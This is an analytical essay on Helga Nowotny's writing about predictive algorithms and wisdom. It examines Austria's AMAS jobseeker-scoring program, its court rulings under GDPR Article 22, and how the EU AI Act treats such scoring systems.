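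Nowotny, however, already worries that too many organisations can see into the mirror world. Records that help an epidemiologist can also help an insurer or the police. Denying that anyone owns data does not settle who may look at them, or for what purpose. If the employment agency opened its files, outside researchers might discover that its threshold makes people miss out on jobs, but they would also learn about its clients' illnesses and debts. The proposal can guide a decision only once someone adds rules about access and purpose.

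Nowotny wants governments and other institutions to plan beyond the next generation, which she calls "cathedral thinking," a phrase she takes from the physicist Stephen Hawking. The builders of medieval cathedrals knew they would not live to see them finished. Nowotny wants people to take the same view of climate change, where, as Mager explains, calculated tipping points require action now for the sake of the distant future. The idea can guide spending, since a finance ministry would build different sea walls if it counted flood damage in 2100 almost as heavily as damage next year.

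However, cathedral thinking fits awkwardly with the rest of the book. The tipping points are themselves predictions, so Nowotny is asking people to commit large sums based on models whose results, she warns elsewhere, they seldom question. The medieval builders are also an odd model for someone who fears losing the belief in an open future, since they lived long before it arose. They could work for people they would never meet partly because they thought the future was in God's hands and would still need a cathedral. Someone who expects the future to be different has a reason to build things that later generations can alter or take down.

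Nowotny's last proposal is to turn control into care. She thinks AI's monitoring of people threatens them with surveillance but also gives them an opportunity to take control back and transform it. Whoever runs the monitoring would have to change how they use it. For example, the agency could use a low score to offer a client more help instead of less. Only the purpose of the score would change, which fits Nowotny's view that the power of algorithms depends on what people do with them.

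Care can still do harm when the people providing it do not understand causes. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a medical centre withheld radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped. An agency that gave all its help to clients with low scores could make a similar mistake if those clients gained less from training than others did. A person may also not want the care that someone else's monitoring has selected for her. To guide decisions, care therefore needs both the proposal about causes and a right to refuse.

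### What wisdom means

Nowotny's general word for what is missing is wisdom. In the introduction to *In AI We Trust*, she writes that people will need much of it to understand how AI affects and limits human agency. Mager explains that society has to cultivate this wisdom, which means using algorithms for the great problems of the time while staying aware of their limits and still treating the future as open. When asked for a definition in 2026, Nowotny told the Complexity Science Hub that wisdom means being open to experience, approaching knowledge from different perspectives, and being prepared for unexpected change. Wisdom in this sense is a disposition, so it can help someone judge a hard case better but doesn't provide a rule for deciding it.

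In *Zukunft braucht Weisheit* (Matthes & Seitz, January 2026), Nowotny takes up the theme through her own career. The book began as an interview with Elena Esposito. A reader in Hong Kong suggested turning the interview into a memoir, which appeared in English as *Future Needs Wisdom* (2024), and the German book builds on that. Nowotny calls it a hybrid and insists that it is not an autobiography. It alternates chapters on her working life with essays on current questions. The opening essay goes back to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which she reread while writing about predictive algorithms. In a lecture under the same title, announced by IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, she asked what the epic has in common with the fantasies of immortality of certain Silicon Valley executives.

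The German science magazine Spektrum headed its review of the new book with the idea that wisdom means embracing uncertainty, and added that for Nowotny wisdom is unthinkable without modesty. Both ideas continue the thinking of the earlier book. Her appeal to young people, especially young scientists, to become "competent rebels" is newer. She wants them to question what exists, because people made the prevailing norms and can change them, but also to acquire the knowledge and command of the rules that change requires. She writes that rebellion without competence does not get far under political pressure, while competence alone can decline into useful idiocy or irrelevance.

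The idea of a competent rebel is more definite than wisdom, because it describes someone who might exist inside the employment agency. One example would be a statistician who knew how the program worked, suspected that the threshold was creating the failures it predicted, and knew which manager could authorise a trial. A jobseeker has little chance of becoming a competent rebel, because jobseekers never see the score.

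### The reviewers' disagreement

Patel writes that Nowotny asks provocative questions in *In AI We Trust* without becoming too prescriptive, and calls this "the mark of a good book". Herzfeld also finds provocative questions in it, and can imagine graduate students and lay readers debating them, but considers Nowotny vague about how to bring about her new ethos. Patel's standard suits the chapters on the mirror world and on progress, where a good question may be the most anyone can offer. It suits the chapter on ethics less well, because Nowotny criticizes other people's checklists there, and an official who has to approve a program next week needs something to replace them.

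Herzfeld also objects that the book doesn't discuss the energy and water that AI consumes, which she expected it to cover because it opens with the Anthropocene. She concludes that Nowotny uses the term in a social sense and should have either said so or dropped it. The omission is hard to excuse, because Nowotny complains in the introduction that people rarely think about digitalisation and sustainability together. Nowotny later mentions the point in *Bringing back friction* (2025), which describes AI as dependent on infrastructures that need "huge amounts of energy and water".

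Mager gives the most favourable of these judgements on the book's scholarship. For her, the book stands out for its broad frame, which places AI in a longer history and connects it with Nowotny's earlier research on time and uncertainty. Her reservation comes in the review's final sentence, where she leaves it to the reader's imagination whether wisdom also calls for radical measures against the climate crisis, global inequality and capitalist exploitation. Nowotny's definition of wisdom doesn't settle this question, because being prepared for unexpected change is a reason for one minister to close coal plants early, in case the climate warms faster than the models predict, and for another to wait, in case the models are wrong.

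## Generative AI, European law and the book's influence

In the introduction to *In AI We Trust*, Nowotny recalls that she "stumbled into an eye-opening conference" on digital humanism when it was still growing from a trend into a movement. The movement's founding text, the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, came out of a workshop at TU Wien in spring 2019. The manifesto calls on designers to build technology that promotes democracy and inclusion, regulators to intervene against technology monopolies, and researchers to work across disciplines. It also demands that humans continue to make any decision that could affect human rights. Nowotny later contributed a chapter on the tensions ahead to one of the movement's books, *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022).

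An institution can meet the demand for human decisions without changing much, because a counsellor who always follows a score still formally makes the decision. The manifesto does not settle how much weight a score may carry before the human decision becomes a formality, a question European courts have since had to consider.

### The preface on GPT-4

Nowotny wrote the preface to the German edition soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. She explains that a large language model estimates how likely one word is to follow another and uses these estimates to simulate conversation. She writes that such systems cannot think, understand or reason with abstract concepts, and adds "noch nicht" (not yet). She also says they have no concept of facts, cannot name their sources, and make so many mistakes that they are extremely unreliable.

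Part of this list is now out of date. Chatbots that search the web link to the pages they used. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs step by step, so the claim that AI cannot reason with abstract concepts no longer holds. A correct proof doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether these systems understand what they prove. The complaint about reliability holds up better, since leading models still make up answers to questions they cannot answer, though some do so far more often than others. Nowotny's "not yet" allowed for such advances, and she already credited GPT-4 with mathematical ability far beyond most people's.

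Nowotny expects routine mental work in law offices, newsrooms, schools and public administration to be automated, as routine factory work was. Earlier automation eventually created new jobs, but she leaves open whether and how fast that will happen again. Economic historians compare generative AI with electrification, which transformed economies between about 1880 and 1910. Nowotny thinks society will have less time to adjust this time.

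Nowotny sees the greatest dangers in politics, where a small elite at the head of international corporations has disproportionate influence on democratic institutions, and the corporations' platforms let others manipulate public opinion. Private investment has also led to what she calls an "industrial takeover" of public research, as companies recruit the best people before universities can. She finds it perverse that demands for more safety make the companies more secretive, because they can argue that openness would help people exploit weaknesses. That argument has some merit, since published details of a security flaw do help attackers, but it better supports showing the details to independent inspectors in confidence than withholding them from everyone.

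A discussion evening at TU Wien took up the same theme. CAIML's announcement, *Can Machines Save the World?*, puts the private share of AI funding at 90 per cent and names turning AI into a public good as the main challenge. According to TU Wien Informatics, Nowotny argues that developers' current approach is rooted in behaviourism because they train models to "behave" in desired ways. This bears directly on the question in her preface of whose values should guide AI, since someone has to choose which behaviours, such as politeness or caution, the training rewards.

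### From scores to systems that write and act

A jobseeker's score is a prediction about that person's future, and the jobseeker or an official can act on it. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and the prediction comes true as soon as the program writes that word, without anyone changing their behaviour. Working by prediction is therefore not enough to make the paradox of prediction apply to language models.

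Nowotny's argument about prediction does apply when generated text contains a forecast. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether she should study law and reads that her prospects are poor. If she gives up the plan, she will never find out whether the answer was right. Nowotny's account of misplaced trust is, if anything, more plausible here than for scores, because fluent advice often comes without a percentage to remind the student that it is uncertain. In the preface, Nowotny refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the habit of treating a thing as if it had beliefs and aims. She argues that generative systems exploit this habit by using "I" and an emotional tone.

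Systems that act on their own are harder to fit into Nowotny's account. For example, a company might let an AI agent place its orders. The agent estimates that a small supplier will probably go bankrupt and moves the orders elsewhere, and the supplier then goes bankrupt for lack of orders. The prediction has fulfilled itself although nobody at the company saw or believed it. Nowotny's second and third steps, in which people credit an algorithm with superior knowledge and adapt to it, play no part except in the original decision to use the agent. The managers have lost some control by delegating, but they may know perfectly well what they delegated.

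The word "agency" also changes its meaning. In 2021 Nowotny could treat the belief that an algorithm acts as a mistake, because a score does nothing until somebody uses it. A program that places orders does act, whether or not it understands what it is doing. CAIML also warns that people who hand agency to devices and believe their predictions may turn machines' control over them into a self-fulfilling prophecy. If managers expect AI to make all purchasing decisions soon, they may stop training buyers, and after a few years they will have no one else to make those decisions.

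### Austria's jobseeker algorithm

The invented employment agency has a real counterpart in AMS, the Austrian employment service whose algorithm Nowotny mentions. AMS began developing the program, called AMAS, in 2016 and planned to require advisers to use it from January 2021. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's highest administrative court, the program used ten kinds of data: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case at AMS. It used no data on motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

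The program used fixed thresholds to sort clients into three groups. Clients had high prospects if their estimated chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work within seven months was above 66 per cent, and low prospects if their estimated chance of at least 180 days' work within two years was below 25 per cent. Everyone else was in the middle group, where AMS intended to concentrate its support. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that clients with low prospects would still have had access to 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not to expensive specialist training. The real rule was therefore much milder than the invented one, which denied all support to clients with low scores.

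Allhutter, Mager and colleagues examined the design in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020). Mager later reviewed Nowotny's book, so her praise for its treatment of algorithms is informed but not independent of her own research. The study drew attention to the model's coefficients, the numbers by which each characteristic raises or lowers the estimate. In a published version, the coefficient was −0.14 for being a woman, −0.15 for having care duties and −0.67 for a health impairment. The program applied the deduction for care duties only to women.

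These figures are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so their effect on a person's chance depends on where that person starts. A man with a 67 per cent chance of short-term employment has odds of about 2 to 1 and belongs to the high group. For a woman with the same record, the model multiplies the odds by about 0.87, which lowers her chance to 64 per cent and puts her in the middle group. If she also has care duties, her chance falls to about 60 per cent, while a father with the same duties stays at 67. If the man had a health impairment, his chance would be about 51 per cent.

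AMS defended the deductions as a description of a labour market that treats these groups worse. That may be accurate, but once an office uses the description to distribute help, it also affects who gets that help. A deduction would not always have harmed the person it applied to. The woman in the example would have gained, since the middle group was to receive the most support. But a similar deduction in the long-term model could have moved a woman near the lower threshold into the group without access to specialist training, so the deductions most threatened those who were already worst placed.

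The 2020 study analysed documents about the program rather than records of what happened to clients, so it does not show the discrimination that Mager describes in her review. AMS piloted AMAS from the end of 2018 but never introduced it nationwide. Nobody has shown that the program's scores were self-fulfilling, and AMS can no longer test this on the old records. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete all the data in autumn 2020, along with nearly everything it had developed for about 2.5 million euros.

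### When a score counts as a decision

The deletion followed a ban that Austria's data protection authority imposed in August 2020. The authority argued that AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis, and that the program made decisions prohibited by Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if a contract requires such a decision, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law permits it and includes safeguards. AMS replied that its advisers always made the final decision. The Federal Administrative Court accepted this in December 2020 and lifted the ban.

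In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank then decides whether to lend, and a low score led it to refuse in almost all cases. The judges held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank's action depends decisively on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain the method because it did not know it.

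Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this reasoning to AMAS and overturned the earlier judgment. It held that the law need only define the public task clearly, and rejected the authority's view that a statute must describe the data processing itself. On Article 22, however, the judges held that a score counts as a decision if it decisively determines the group to which a client is assigned, even when an adviser formally makes the final choice.

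The test is unusually close to Nowotny's argument that an algorithm's power depends on people's behaviour. Under the test, the same program makes a prohibited decision in an office where advisers follow its scores, but gives permissible advice in one where they don't. However, the test does not require anyone to be under an illusion, since an adviser with ten minutes for each client may follow a score despite doubting it.

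The case then returned to the Federal Administrative Court, which again decided for AMS on 1 September 2025, the latest ruling in the dispute. According to PPC Land, the judges found the advisers' involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Advisers had to interview each client first, could see an explanation of the score, and were authorised or even obliged to depart from it. The program could not overwrite their corrections, and managers could monitor how often advisers made them. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not permit an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

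These safeguards go beyond a formal sign-off. But the judges were assessing a plan, because compulsory use of the algorithm never began. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their own discretion. The court saw no indication that AMS's advisers would do so despite their instructions. Knowing how often advisers corrected scores would not have settled the matter, because an adviser who changes one score in a hundred may be careless or may have a very good program. AMS could have learned more by giving advisers practice cases with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they caught.

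The victory has no practical effect on AMAS. VOL.AT quotes AMS head Johannes Kopf as saying that the service will not revive the program and that today one would probably use AI instead of its regression calculations.

### What the AI Act adds

Kopf's distinction matters for the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, because the law covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. It is debatable whether an old-fashioned regression meets that definition, but a successor built on machine learning clearly would.

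The provision of the Act that most directly addresses Nowotny's worry has applied since February 2025. It bans the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, which requires that people be judged on what they have done. The police may still use AI to support an assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places rather than people.

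The legislators chose supervision for other uses. The list of high-risk systems includes programs for recruiting staff, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services. A program like AMAS would probably belong in the last category. Describing it as merely preparatory would not exempt it, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Providers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on an output, and can disregard or reverse that output. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

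Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the uses just listed. Public authorities already using such systems had until 2030 to comply under the original timetable. Makers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4 must provide technical documentation and a summary of the training data, among other duties. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Article 22 of the GDPR applies regardless of these dates, so it remains the more dependable protection for a jobseeker in December 2026.

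One clause of the Act, on what it calls feedback loops, comes close to the mathematics of performative prediction. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This would cover a program that retrains itself on data about jobseekers it has already deprived of support, but not the invented agency if its program stopped learning before release and the managers applied the same threshold every year. The duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy would not help, since both of the agency's possible scores are accurate. No article requires a public body to compare outcomes for similar people with and without the support that a score controls.

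The rules also leave out most of the everyday predictions that Nowotny begins with. A book recommendation has no legal or similarly significant effect, and a health forecast that someone consults and follows at home is usually a private matter. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the very largest platforms to offer recommendations that do not use profiling, but users have to select this option. This restraint is reasonable, because a law that tried to stop people from following advice would take away more of their freedom than the advice does. But if Nowotny is right that many small acts of compliance can close off a society's future, rights that individuals assert against single decisions will not address the problem.

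In her preface, Nowotny compares regulation with the race between Achilles and the tortoise, because it always lags behind technology. She welcomes European and American attempts to regulate AI, but doubts that they will achieve the control people expect over other technologies. She suggests that AI may need entirely new institutions and a new kind of legislation that is continually revised in the light of experience. The AI Act has some of these features. It created a European AI Office and requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. Legislators can also use revision to give companies and authorities more time, as the proposed postponement would, and whether that counts as learning from experience depends on how they use the time.

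### Who has taken up the book

*In AI We Trust* appeared too late to have had most of the influence on legislation that a reader might suspect. The GDPR dates from 2016. The Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, five months before the book appeared, and the draft already included employment in its high-risk list and contained a warning about automation bias. The final text refers to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, but not to Nowotny. In the Austrian case, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof argues from statutes, legal commentaries and the SCHUFA ruling.

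The ban on predicting crime by profiling is the only measure here whose timing would have allowed the book to influence it. The ban was not in the Commission's draft, and the European Parliament pressed for it during the negotiations. Fair Trials and other civil-rights organisations had campaigned publicly for such a ban, which is enough to explain its adoption. Nowotny raises a similar concern about police profiling, but that is not evidence that legislators had read her.

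Some of the research closest to the book also predates it. Perdomo and colleagues published their theory of performative prediction in 2020, and Allhutter, Mager and colleagues published their study of AMAS the same year. The book therefore took its Austrian example from an existing public controversy.

There is better evidence for the book's reception than for its influence on policy. Nowotny has continued to lecture on its theme, and IIASA's *Future requires wisdom* still describes a future that people entrust to predictive algorithms. Reviews, translations and invitations show that people found the book worth discussing. Showing that it influenced policy would require more specific evidence, such as an impact assessment or a parliamentary report that relies on a point it cites from the book.
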